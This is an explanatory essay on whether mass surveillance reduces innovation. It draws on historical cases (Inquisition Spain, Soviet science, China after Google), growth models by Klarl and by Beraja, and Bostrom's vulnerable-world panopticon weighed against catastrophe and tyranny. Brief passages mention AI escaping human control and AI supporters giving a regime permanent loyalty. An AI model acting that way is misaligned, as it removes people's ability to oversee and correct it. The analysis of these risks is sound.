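Places in Spain with no recorded Inquisition trials had a median income of €19,450 per person, compared with less than €18,000 where the Inquisition had been active in more than three years out of four. Drelichman and colleagues estimate that Spain's output would be 4.1% higher today if the Inquisition had never existed. They also found less trust and less education in heavily persecuted places. On average, 47.5% of people had secondary or higher education, and this share would be 2.7 percentage points lower in a town with trials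 in half of all years than in a town with none.

The measure is higher for a large town than for a village even if each resident faces the same risk, because the town will see a trial in more years. The researchers controlled for present population, and in another test they also matched places by their population in 1528. Places with trials in more years still had lower income, education and trust.

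Drelichman and colleagues also checked whether the Inquisition had chosen poor places. It funded itself through fines and confiscations, so it had reason to prefer rich ones, and it was five times as active in places that had early hospitals, a sign of local wealth. If rich towns tend to stay rich, controlling for hospitals should have made the estimated harm larger. The estimate fell by a third instead, perhaps because this test covered only about a quarter as many municipalities. The researchers don't claim to have proved strict causation.

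The study provides better evidence about punishment than about surveillance. The Inquisition held about 380 trials a year across Spain and, according to the study, worked through fear of a few visible examples rather than widespread surveillance. An AI system could watch far more people but might frighten them less than public burnings did.

The study also measures income and education, not invention. Evidence on early modern scholars is suggestive but has another explanation. *Nepotism vs. intergenerational transmission of human capital in Academia (1088–1800)* found that 49.8% of scholars at Catholic institutions published nothing, compared with 13.3% at Protestant ones. It links the gap partly to nepotism, since a university that appoints professors' sons may get weaker scholars even without persecution.

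### What happened when China lost Google

In 2010 Google closed its search site in mainland China after a public dispute with the government. Researchers have used its departure to study how much inventors depend on access to information. *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* reports a large and lasting fall in the amount and quality of innovation at Chinese firms that relied on foreign knowledge. The fall was greater at firms with fewer other sources of foreign information, and affected firms cited fewer foreign patents afterwards.

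Many people in China could still use Google until 1 June 2014, when the government blocked it completely. Zheng and Wang compared patents from China with similar patents from nearby regions before and after the block. Inventors in China became less likely to draw on ideas far from their own field. The effect was stronger in technologies close to science and weaker for inventors with many collaborators, who could presumably learn about such ideas from colleagues.

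Academics may have suffered too. In *Information accessibility and knowledge creation*, Hussinger and Palladini (2024) compared economists in China with those in neighbouring regions and warned that the Chinese scholars risk falling persistently behind their foreign peers.

These studies measure the effect of blocking information, not of watching people. After the Snowden leaks, some Americans avoided certain searches even though they were still free to make them. Chinese engineers after 2014 couldn't use Google without getting around the block, whether or not they feared being watched. The two effects may overlap a little, because people who switched to a Chinese search engine may have expected the government to see more of their searches. But we can learn little from these studies about how much a country would harm innovation if it watched every search and blocked none.

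### Soviet science

The Soviet Union used informers, censorship and terror, yet it launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person in space in 1961. Its physicists won Nobel prizes in 1958, 1962 and 1964. Its biologists fared much worse because Stalin backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. In 1948 the state banned teaching and research in the field. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, had already died in prison. Genetics didn't regain official standing until the mid-1960s.

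Differences in surveillance can't easily explain this contrast. Nuclear physicists were probably among the most closely watched scientists in the country. They worked in closed cities under Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police. Sergei Korolev, who led the work on the satellite, had spent years in a labour camp and in prison design offices.

Physicists had money, political protection and a goal their rulers badly wanted to achieve, and no official could fake the result of a bomb test. In genetics, the state chose the wrong theory and punished people who disagreed, while officials could blame failed harvests on bad weather or sabotage.

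The successes also had foreign help. The first Soviet atomic bomb closely followed an American design that spies had supplied. In the late 1960s, the government decided to base its main computers on IBM's, although Soviet engineers had built capable machines of their own.

Soviet physics therefore shows that scientists can do first-rate work under surveillance, but not that surveillance helped them. Physicists might have achieved more with freer travel and fewer arrests, and nobody can count the talented students who avoided science or never got a place.

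### China's present record

China is a harder case because its success extends well beyond a few favoured fields. In 2021, *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* placed China roughly level with Germany or Britain in high-quality AI research. It also predicted that China's institutions would keep the country at a disadvantage in conventional innovation for the foreseeable future, but that prediction has held up poorly.

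Applicants from China filed about 1.8 million patent applications in 2024, compared with about 500,000 by applicants from the United States, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization. In the 2025 Nature Index, which measures contributions to leading natural science and health journals, China's score was about 45% higher than America's. China also reached the top ten of the Global Innovation Index for the first time in 2025.

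China's industry has advanced too. The International Federation of Robotics reported in 2025 that China had installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and the International Energy Agency found that the country made more than 70% of the world's electric cars. Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released some of the strongest AI models anyone can download, although American firms still lead overall.

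The patent total exaggerates China's lead. The government set a target of raising annual patent applications, including those for designs and minor inventions, from 1.2 million in 2010 to 2 million by 2015. Such a target gives officials a reason to reward quantity. Most Chinese applicants also seek protection only in China. These objections apply less to the journal figures, because editors and reviewers choose what to publish.

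China's large population also contributes to its total output. China files about 1,300 patent applications per million people, compared with roughly 1,500 in the United States and 5,700 in South Korea. In the Nature Index, the American score per person is nearly three times China's. But total output matters for the technological frontier, since one good battery design can be used worldwide.

China is unusually innovative for an autocracy. In 2020 data described by LSE, non-democracies had lower innovation scores than democracies on average, and most of the large autocracies it highlights scored about as expected for their economic size. China and Vietnam scored well above what their economic size would predict. Both combine one-party rule with decades of market reform, which suggests that surveillance and autocracy alone can't explain their high scores.

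### What China's rise refutes

China's record shows that an autocracy can keep its people under mass surveillance and still innovate at the frontier rather than only imitate. Its firms now lead in batteries and electric cars, and its scientists produce a large share of the world's best research.

It remains possible that China would have invented even more with less surveillance. Under Mao Zedong, China was a very poor autocracy in which neighbours and colleagues already informed on one another. After 1978 the government let farmers sell crops for themselves, allowed private firms and invited foreign investment. Income grew rapidly for three decades before AI cameras became common. Market reform therefore explains China's rise much better than surveillance does.

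The timing doesn't show that surveillance was harmless either. China's academic freedom score fell by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 between 2011 and 2021, according to Audretsch and colleagues, while its research output rose sharply. But spending on science and the number of graduates also grew greatly, which could easily have hidden a loss of several per cent in output from fear or self-censorship.

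China's productivity growth has been less impressive than its patenting. World Bank economists estimated in 2020 that the country's total factor productivity grew by 2.8% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis, but by only 0.7% a year from 2009 to 2018. Surveillance expanded during the slowdown, but so did debt-funded construction, and the easiest gains from copying foreign technology were running out. Neither the slowdown nor the patent boom is therefore good evidence of how surveillance affects innovation or growth.

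China has also drawn on knowledge from freer countries. Its scientists have trained abroad and read foreign journals, and its firms have learned from foreign partners. The losses after Google's exit suggest that this access mattered. One country may therefore be able to watch its researchers closely and still import ideas that need more freedom to develop. If every country watched its researchers that closely, there would be fewer such ideas to import.

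### How much of the effect comes from surveillance

The gap in innovation between autocracies and democracies doesn't set an upper limit on how much surveillance reduces innovation. If state funding adds 10% to a country's inventions and surveillance removes 8%, the country will look slightly more inventive than average, and the comparison won't show the loss.

Surveillance and punishment also make each other more effective, so there may be no single correct way to divide the lost innovation between them. Suppose, with invented figures, that punishment alone would reduce a country's inventions by 2% and surveillance alone by 1%, but the two together would reduce them by 6% because the police would know whom to punish. Ending only surveillance would recover 4 of those 6 percentage points and ending only punishment would recover 5, so the two effects add up to more than the total loss.

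Surveillance can also replace some punishment. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* discusses research suggesting that this has happened in some modern autocracies. The change could keep some scientists out of prison while making everyone else more cautious.

The most informative evidence on surveillance therefore comes from comparisons within one country, such as between East German counties, though even these don't fully separate the effects of surveillance from those of the punishment that came with it. Cross-country evidence indicates that restricting information and academic freedom probably harms invention, especially at the frontier, but that money, markets and access to foreign ideas can outweigh the harm for a long time.

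A democracy that adopts mass surveillance would keep its courts, elections and free press, at least at first, so it has no reason to expect the full loss that studies attribute to autocracy. But it would have less to gain than China did from market reform or copying foreign technology, so even a small loss of new ideas would be harder to make up.

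## Growth models that weigh more data against less creativity

The evidence that police data help firms comes from different studies than the evidence that fear makes people cautious, so neither shows which effect is larger. Economists have combined the two effects in theoretical models. These models can't supply the missing measurements, but they show how large the gain from data would have to be to make up for lost creativity. They also help show whether a country's income would drop once or grow more slowly for good.

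### Both effects in one equation

Klarl and colleagues built the most direct model of this trade-off in 2023. It was still a working paper at the end of 2025, according to *Karpa CV Dec 25* (Karpa, 2025). In the model, researchers produce new ideas at this rate:

Ṅ = η̄ × (G/Y)^(−ω) × N^φ × D^ξ × L^(1−ξ)

N is the stock of existing ideas, such as algorithms, and Ṅ is the number of new ones per year. G is the amount of surveillance, Y is the country's output, D is data and L is the number of researchers. η̄ covers everything else that affects how productive research is. The data come from two sources:

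D = Dc^β × Dg^(1−β), where Dg = m × G

Dc is private data, which people create as they buy things. Dg is government data, and m is the amount each unit of surveillance produces.

The exponents set the strength of each effect. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, doubling an input multiplies the flow of new ideas by 2^0.5, or about 1.41.

| Exponent | What it measures | Value in the paper |
|---|---|---|
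| φ | How much existing ideas help researchers find new ones | 0.85 |
| ξ | The weight of data relative to researchers | 0.5 |
| β | The weight of private data relative to government data | None given |
| ω | How strongly surveillance reduces creativity | None given |

The values for φ and ξ come from *Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy* (Cong, Xie and Zhang, 2021), whose model does not include government surveillance.

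Klarl and colleagues assume the creativity penalty rather than estimate it. They argue that repression discourages entrepreneurs and that psychological pressure makes researchers less inventive. They let the penalty parameter ω take any value from 0, which means no penalty, up to 1.

### The break-even condition

Surveillance enters the equation twice. It adds government data, which multiplies new ideas by G^(ξ(1−β)), and it reduces creativity, which multiplies them by G^(−ω). With everything else held fixed, the flow of ideas is therefore proportional to:

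G^(ξ(1−β) − ω)

More surveillance produces more ideas only if ξ(1−β) is greater than ω. With the paper's value of ξ = 0.5 and an illustrative β of 0.8, the break-even value of ω is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Nobody has measured ω. If it is 0.05, doubling surveillance increases the flow of ideas by about 3.5% (2^0.05 ≈ 1.035), but if it is 0.2, the same doubling reduces the flow by about 7% (2^(−0.1) ≈ 0.93).

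The answer should also differ between fields. Police footage is very useful for face recognition and hardly at all for chemistry, but chemists may be just as afraid of surveillance as software engineers. Suppose 2% of a country's new ideas come from a field where β is 0.2, and the other 98% come from fields that use no government data. If ω is only 0.05, doubling surveillance raises ideas by 27% in the first field and lowers them by 3.4% in the rest, which leaves the country with 2.8% fewer ideas overall.

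The equation also keeps its exponents constant, so surveillance either helps at every level or harms at every level. This has implausible implications. If ω is below the break-even value, a country with no surveillance would have no new ideas, and if ω is above it, the flow of ideas would grow without limit as surveillance approached zero. In practice, a firm's first million images of faces probably help it more than its tenth million, and the penalty may also change as surveillance spreads. The break-even condition is therefore best used for modest changes from a country's current level of surveillance.

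### A one-time loss or slower growth

Suppose one country loses 5% of its income once and then grows by 2% a year, as it did before. Another has no such loss but grows by 1.8% a year instead of 2%. For about 26 years, the second country is less than 5% poorer than it would have been. After a century it is 18% poorer, while the first country is still only 5% poorer.

Klarl and colleagues find that surveillance has no lasting effect on the growth rate. They assume that surveillance grows as fast as output in the long run, which keeps G/Y and the creativity penalty constant. A constant penalty slows growth at first. But because φ is below 1, a given amount of research adds a smaller percentage to the stock of ideas as that stock grows. In a country that finds fewer ideas, the stock grows more slowly, so this percentage also falls more slowly. The country's growth rate therefore gradually recovers,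 though its income stays lower than it would have been without the penalty.

The paper's formula for long-run growth includes population growth, since more people means more researchers, but not ω or β. The paper sets population growth at 2% a year, and its settings give growth in income per person of about 1.7% a year. With a constant population, long-run growth would be zero. China, which inspired the model, has had a shrinking population since 2022, so the formula is a poor guide to its growth.

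The gain from data and the loss of creativity cancel out exactly in the long run, as the paper describes, but only in their effect on the growth rate. Income still ends up higher or lower depending on which effect was stronger, and the difference can be large.

Suppose surveillance permanently makes research 7% less productive, as in the example with ω at 0.2, and otherwise leaves the growth of data and the number of researchers unchanged. With the paper's settings, income growth would initially fall from about 1.67% to 1.56% a year. Income would be 5% lower than otherwise after 50 years, nearly 10% lower after a century and eventually 37% lower. Half of that final loss would take about 240 years to build up. Economists would call this a one-time loss because growth eventually recovers, but nobody alive when it began would be able to distinguish it from a permanent slowdown.

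These figures depend heavily on φ. If φ were 0.5 instead of 0.85, the final loss would be 13%.

In the model in *Endogenous Growth Under Multiple Uses of Data* (2021), by contrast, firms can reuse data in every later period once they have removed personal details, so even a constant yearly supply can keep growth going. In this model, a policy that changed how much data researchers had could permanently change the growth rate.

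### If surveillance grows faster than output

If surveillance grows faster than the economy, the ratio of surveillance to output (G/Y) rises and the creativity penalty worsens every year. The flow of ideas then keeps changing relative to its previous path instead of changing once. If G/Y rises by 2% a year and β is still 0.8, the flow of ideas would fall by about 0.2% a year relative to that path when ω is 0.2, and rise by about 0.1% a year when ω is 0.05.

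Spending on surveillance can't grow faster than output forever. If it started at 1% of output and its share rose by 2% a year, it would equal all of output after about 230 years. But AI lets a government watch more people for the same money, and people presumably react to how closely they think the state watches them, whatever the surveillance costs.

In the model, the creativity penalty depends only on G/Y, not on how much data the state collects. When AI lets each unit of surveillance yield more data, m rises and researchers gain data, but the penalty stays the same. Better AI surveillance therefore always helps innovation in the model. If people instead become more cautious as the state collects more data on them, better AI again involves a trade-off between data and creativity, and the break-even condition applies to improvements in AI too.

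The model's long-run path also fits the present badly. With the paper's settings, data per person fall by 3.5% a year because richer people give up less of their privacy. Surveillance grows as fast as output, so each unit of it must yield about 5% less government data every year, whereas AI has been pushing that yield up.

### Faster growth that leaves people worse off

A July 2020 draft of the study of Chinese police contracts contained another growth model, which does not include any loss of creativity. Beraja and colleagues divide the economy into government software, commercial software and everything else. In the model, economies of scope from surveillance data raise the profits of firms with government contracts, so more firms invest in new products and the economy grows faster.

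Faster growth doesn't necessarily benefit households, because resources spent on surveillance and research are not available for consumption today. Whether the growth makes up for the lost consumption depends on how useful government data are in commercial products. Beraja and colleagues give this usefulness a weight between 0 and 1. If the weight is below 0.75, households are best off with no surveillance. Above that, some surveillance is worthwhile even if nobody values the security it provides, and in their main example the best level is 22% of all spending. If private data are a much closer substitute for government data, the best level falls to 13%.

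These percentages are unsuitable for setting real budgets because the model starts, for simplicity, from an economy in which government surveillance software takes up a third of all spending, whereas China spends about 1.4% of GDP on all public security.

The same problem affects their most striking result. They note that the United States spent 0.8% of GDP on domestic security, about 40% less than China's 1.32%. When they cut surveillance by 40% in the model, yearly growth falls from 6% to 4.8%. But that cut takes surveillance from a third of the economy to a fifth, while the actual spending gap between the two countries is about half a percentage point of GDP.

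Growth changes permanently in this model because it assumes that a given amount of research spending always yields the same number of new products, however many already exist. But the evidence favours the assumption that ideas get harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors in which steady progress has required ever more research effort. If this holds for surveillance software, extra police data would raise income but would not permanently raise the growth rate.

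The draft also considers the case where households dislike government data collection. A country can then be better off with less surveillance and slower growth. By the January 2022 version, Beraja and colleagues had dropped the growth model and kept only a model of a single firm.

### Measurements that would settle the sign

Researchers would need to estimate ω and the combined weight of government data, ξ(1−β), preferably field by field.

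The police contracts allow a rough estimate of ξ(1−β). Data-rich contracts came with about 50 times as many cameras per person as data-scarce ones, but the increase in commercial releases was only about a third larger. If cameras stand for government data and releases for ideas, ξ(1−β) is about 0.07. This estimate errs on the high side because it ignores the releases that both groups would have made anyway. It also comes from face recognition, where police data should matter most, so the figure for the whole economy is probably far lower.

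The early draft on East Germany found about 20% more patents with one standard deviation fewer informers, which would imply an ω of roughly 0.4. Compared with 0.07, that value would make surveillance clearly harmful, but the patent result is too unreliable to settle the question.

Following the same researchers over time would give a good estimate of ω only if surveillance increased while their access to data and the punishments they faced stayed the same. If surveillance doubled, they would produce about 3% fewer ideas if ω is 0.05 and 13% fewer if it is 0.2. The study would have to be large enough to detect a change of a few per cent and long enough to include ideas that take years to develop.

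Comparing countries is unlikely to separate the economic effect of surveillance from that of democracy. In *Quantifying Privacy*, an unpublished paper covering 174 countries since 1960, Shah finds that surveillance within countries falls as democracy rises, with a correlation of −0.86. More surveillance is associated with lower GDP per worker, but the relationship is no longer statistically significant once Shah controls for democracy.

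Beraja and colleagues add that economists know little about how easily firms can replace data with other inputs. If a firm can buy, collect or generate images that work almost as well as police footage, losing the footage does it little harm. In the model by Klarl and colleagues, by contrast, no amount of private data can fully replace government data.

### When AI does the research

AI that does research could reduce the loss of creativity from surveillance, because fear of the police doesn't affect what it searches for. But governments could still restrict what it may study, and people would still choose many of the questions.

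Those human decisions could matter more than before. Suppose choosing a question takes ten days and doing the work takes 90, and cautious researchers need five extra days to settle on a question that looks safe. Their caution makes the project 5% longer. If AI cuts the work to one day, the same five days make the project 45% longer. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several growth models in which the steps that AI can't speed up limit the gains from those it can. It also cites a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can accelerate despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

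Government data could become more or less valuable, depending on whether AI developers run short of good data. Cunningham and colleagues report that some researchers expect a shortage to hold AI back, while others argue that most improvements in algorithms let AI learn more from the same data. A shortage would help governments with exclusive data only if that data is the kind AI developers lack.

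AI could also remove the main reason that growth recovers after a loss. Better AI helps researchers find the next improvement, which partly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If this feedback became strong enough, AI progress would speed up even without more researchers or computing power. A country that fell slightly behind in AI would then improve its AI more slowly, and the gap would widen instead of levelling off.

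Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI ability, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising. The calculation covers only AI research, where progress could accelerate without an equal effect on the rest of the economy.

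## Proposals to watch everyone in order to prevent catastrophe

Mass surveillance could prevent catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of a technology by a person or small group to cause mass death or comparable harm. The growth models leave out this benefit, which might justify mass surveillance even if it made everyone poorer.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

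Nuclear bombs are hard to make because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead found a way to make one from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or eliminated glass. Bostrom leaves open whether a black ball exists, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that none does. His hypothesis concerns disasters that kill at least 15% of the world's population or cut world GDP by more than half for over a decade.

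The argument also requires that somebody would use such a weapon. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. But Bostrom's argument requires only a few, and he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause one whatever the punishment. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. The objection is stronger if the weapon takes skill to make, since most of those people wouldn't have that skill. Still, al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

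Bostrom argues that milder measures would not be enough. Stopping all research would itself be a catastrophe. Restricting materials works only if the materials are scarce, and threats don't deter people who are willing to die. Even halving the number of would-be attackers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. A technology might need a thousand attackers to devastate civilisation, or only one. If one is enough, cutting the number from 8,000 to 4,000 would not reduce the danger.

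That leaves policing that stops almost every attempt, and a global authority that can make every country adopt it, since attackers could work from any country that refused. Surveillance would not remove the danger from governments. Bostrom says stronger control at home could even make wars between states worse.

### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. Software interprets the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors, which include most buildings and cars.

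Bostrom calculates that the system would take less than 1% of world GDP if it cost about $140 per person per year. The $140 figure is hypothetical, not an estimate of the actual cost. At today's population, it comes to about $1.15 trillion a year. Software would have to make nearly all the judgements, because if it passed just one minute of video per person per day to human officers, watching it all would take 17 million of them working eight hours every day.

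Bostrom suggests that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many crimes and could help social practices that a lack of trust now holds back. The evidence on ordinary cameras is much less encouraging, though a tag would record far more than a street camera. In East Germany, heavier surveillance left people less trusting, although informers were the cause there.

Bostrom told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". It gives one reason in favour of surveillance but doesn't judge whether the reasons for it outweigh those against. He warns in the paper that despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and that people who feel permanently on the record might become "more guarded and blandly conventional".

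A reliable surveillance system would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might leave only days to react. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. But people could become cautious even if the cameras were only on standby, as they did after the Snowden leaks revealed existing surveillance.

### Applying the argument to advanced AI

AI could make the argument for watching everyone more urgent if it let a novice do what once took a team of experts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a lightly regulated world in which advanced AI eventually reaches terrorists. It says surveillance might prevent harm there, but leaves the conditions under which it could work to future research. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* warns both that weapons favouring the attacker could spread and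 leave the world permanently vulnerable, and that AI could help a totalitarian government win control of most of humanity.

*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) also lists catastrophic misuse among the ways AI could lead to disaster. But it argues for restrictions that address specific, measurable risks over broad ones based on hypothetical risks, and it raises concerns about measures that would reserve advanced AI for a select few.

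Watching people would also do little about AI that escapes human control. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models rules that slow AI development to give safety research more time. In one scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The percentages are only illustrative because the inputs are another group's judgements. The rules apply to how AI companies use their computing power, so enforcing them would not require watching everyone.

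### False alarms and missed attackers

Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people would carry out an attack, and that a surveillance system flags 99% of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other people. It would flag 7,920 attackers and about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 innocent people for each attacker. It would miss 80 attackers.

Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support locking up 100 innocent people for every real plotter. To stay within that ratio, the system could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 10,000. To miss fewer than one attacker on average, it would have to catch more than 99.98% of them. The "calibration dilemma" that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe would make it very hard to meet both targets at once. There would also be hardly any real attacks to train the system on.

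Missing 80 people matters because, by Bostrom's reasoning, halving the number of attackers removes much less than half the risk. Catching 99% of them is like halving their number almost seven times. If each halving removes 5% to 10% of the original risk, the system removes only between a third and two thirds of it.

However, a flag would not necessarily lead to prison. In Bostrom's design, an officer first asks the wearer for an explanation, and a short conversation would clear up most mistakes. But if the software reassessed everyone daily with the same error rate, officers would face 8 million false alarms a day. Conversations would help least in laboratories, where someone developing a vaccine may handle the same virus as someone planning an attack. Researchers there would have the most reason to switch to safer topics.

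### Abuse and lasting tyranny

The people who run such a system could use it against critics, rivals or former partners. To guard against this, Bostrom proposes "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must agree before the system can operate and each official sees only the information needed for a decision. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests using AI monitors and wiping their memories, so that no one has to see most of the recordings.

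These safeguards could prevent much everyday abuse, such as an officer looking up a neighbour. They would do less against a government that controls the courts and the engineers, because it could replace the independent bodies or change the software. Bostrom admits that building the system would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism" even if its builders never meant to use it that way. Other governments might also copy the system without its safeguards.

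In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considered whether a totalitarian world government could last. On Econlib (2008), he quotes the chapter's estimate, which he describes as a guess, of a 5% chance that one will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He also warns in the chapter that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could prepare the way for a worse catastrophe.

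Past totalitarian regimes offer some reassurance. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2005) that the main ones did not last very long, and that the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. According to Clare's *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024), foreign competition, resistance at home and trouble over succession have limited such regimes.

A worldwide panopticon would weaken at least two of these limits. Surveillance would make resistance harder to organise, and a global authority would leave no foreign rival. AI could weaken the third because, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, a regime could secure permanent loyalty more easily from AI supporters than from human ones.

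Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a crisis. That is possible, but the careful project would also give any later government a finished surveillance system. Bostrom adds that even a higher risk of tyranny might be worth accepting. That depends on how the risk of tyranny compares with the risk of catastrophe, and *Stable totalitarianism* judges lasting tyranny less likely than some other global catastrophes.

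### Weighing growth against risk

A simple formula puts growth and catastrophe on the same scale. Let Y be this year's income, g its growth rate, δ the yearly chance of a catastrophe that ends all income, and ρ the discount rate, which measures how much less people value later income. The value of all present and future income is then:

Y / (ρ + δ − g)

Suppose ρ is 3.8%, δ is 0.2% and g is 2%. The denominator is then 0.02, so the future is worth 50Y, or fifty times this year's income. The table shows how monitoring would change that value if it cut the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points.

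| Effect of monitoring | Bottom line | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 0.02 | 50Y |
| Risk down 0.1 points, growth down 0.2 | 0.021 | 47.6Y |
| Risk down 0.1 points, growth down 0.05 | 0.0195 | 51.3Y |

In this formula, monitoring is worthwhile only if it cuts risk by more percentage points than it cuts growth. If surveillance instead reduced income once and left growth unchanged, a 5% loss would cancel the benefit of the same cut in risk. Lichter and colleagues linked an income loss of about that size to a one-standard-deviation increase in informers in East Germany. Spending 1% of income on the panopticon would cancel the benefit of cutting risk by 0.02 percentage points.

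Universal surveillance would probably cut today's yearly risk of catastrophe by less than 0.1 percentage points. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses 0.1% in its growth model as the present yearly risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. Even if smaller disasters are more likely, some of the risk comes from wars between states, which freedom tags would not prevent. But if a black ball raised the yearly risk to 10%, it would be worth giving up all growth to bring the risk back down. The case for the panopticon therefore depends heavily on whether such a technology is coming.

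Tyranny adds another term. Let τ be the extra yearly chance that monitoring leads to lasting tyranny, and λ the share of the future's value that tyranny would destroy:

Y / (ρ + δ + λτ − g)

In the favourable case worth 51.3Y, the gain disappears if λτ reaches 0.05 percentage points. This would take a 0.05% yearly chance of tyranny, or about 5% per century, if tyranny destroyed everything of value, and about 10% per century if it destroyed half. Caplan's 5% over a thousand years averages about 0.005% a year, a tenth of the 0.05% threshold. However, Caplan was not estimating how much a worldwide surveillance system would add to the risk, and it could add far more than 0.005% a year.

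### Why richer people should pay more for safety

The formula counts only income, so one point of growth is worth as much as one point of risk. But people value their lives at more than what they earn or spend. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption of $40,000.

Jones asks how long people should use an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. They should continue only while:

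g ≥ δ × v(c)

Here g is the growth that AI brings, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption, c. With v at 6, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points in a given year is worth 0.6 percentage points of that year's growth. By this rule, monitoring that lowered growth by 0.2 points would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by 0.1 points, although it fails the income test.

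Safety becomes more valuable as people get richer. A second car adds less to someone's life than the first did, but dying means losing the use of both. The parameter γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 2 and today's consumption is 1, the value of life relative to consumption is v = 7c − 1, where c is consumption. That makes v 6 today and 13 for people twice as rich, who should therefore give up more than twice as much growth to avoid the same risk.

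The table shows Jones's results for an AI that raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction.

| γ | Best time to use the AI | Final consumption | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With a yearly risk of 2%, people should not use the AI at all in any of these cases. Jones made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

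Poorer people gain more from extra consumption, so Jones expects them to accept more risk. This is a problem for Bostrom's plan, which needs every country to take part. A country where people earn a few hundred dollars a year would have much better uses for $140 per person.

The case for safety is harder to make if AI speeds up medical progress. Jones finds that when γ is 2 and AI only speeds up growth, people should accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 4.9%. If AI also halves the ordinary death rate, they should accept up to 29%, because longer lives and avoided extinction both add years of life. If surveillance made medical researchers more cautious, delayed cures could therefore matter much more than lost income.

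### Growth that pays for safety

Slower growth might also make catastrophe more likely. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects to Bostrom's proposal partly on the grounds that political liberty drives technological progress. In a discussion of the essay, its author accepts that Bostrom offers only one consideration in favour of the panopticon, not a final verdict.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how stagnation could be dangerous. If technology stopped at a level that carried a 0.1% yearly risk, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years and less than a 1% chance of surviving five thousand. Lasting survival requires the yearly risk to keep falling towards zero, and better technology or greater wealth could lower it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that faster growth may raise the yearly risk but shorten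 the dangerous period.

In their main model, the yearly risk is:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, and x is the share of possible consumption that people don't give up for safety. δ̄, α and β set how strongly each affects the risk. At first people are poor and give up nothing, so the risk rises with technology. Later they are rich enough to give up more, and if γ is above 1, the risk eventually falls fast enough for lasting survival to be possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve". In their example, the risk peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has about a 65% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for good.

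Their model suggests a different test for surveillance: whether it cuts the yearly risk by a larger proportion than it slows technology, assuming safety spending at each level of technology stays the same. Slower growth means more time at each level, so slowing growth by 10%, from 2% to 1.8%, raises the total risk by about 11% if the yearly risk is unchanged. If surveillance slowed growth by that much, halving the yearly risk would easily reduce the total risk, but cutting it by 5% would not be enough.

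According to *Summary*, an online digest of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, he objected that an earlier model by Aschenbrenner tied the risk to consumption, when technology itself probably causes the worst dangers. The 2024 model addresses this objection by making the risk depend directly on technology, but it still assumes that governments respond sensibly to danger. If surveillance makes engineers and scientists afraid to report hazards, a richer government may not know where to spend its money.

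Bostrom's urn also suggests another kind of risk, which comes from developing each technology rather than from living with it. If each draw is equally dangerous at any speed, slower growth only postpones the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster growth can raise or lower this kind of risk, so a slowdown caused by surveillance might not reduce safety.

In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Their 2024 version recommends measures against catastrophe only when they are targeted enough and slow general progress only a little. Requiring everyone to wear a camera around their neck would be hard to justify by that standard. Bostrom also suggests that it might be prudent to start with narrower steps, such as tracking key biological materials and monitoring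 scientists in certain laboratories.

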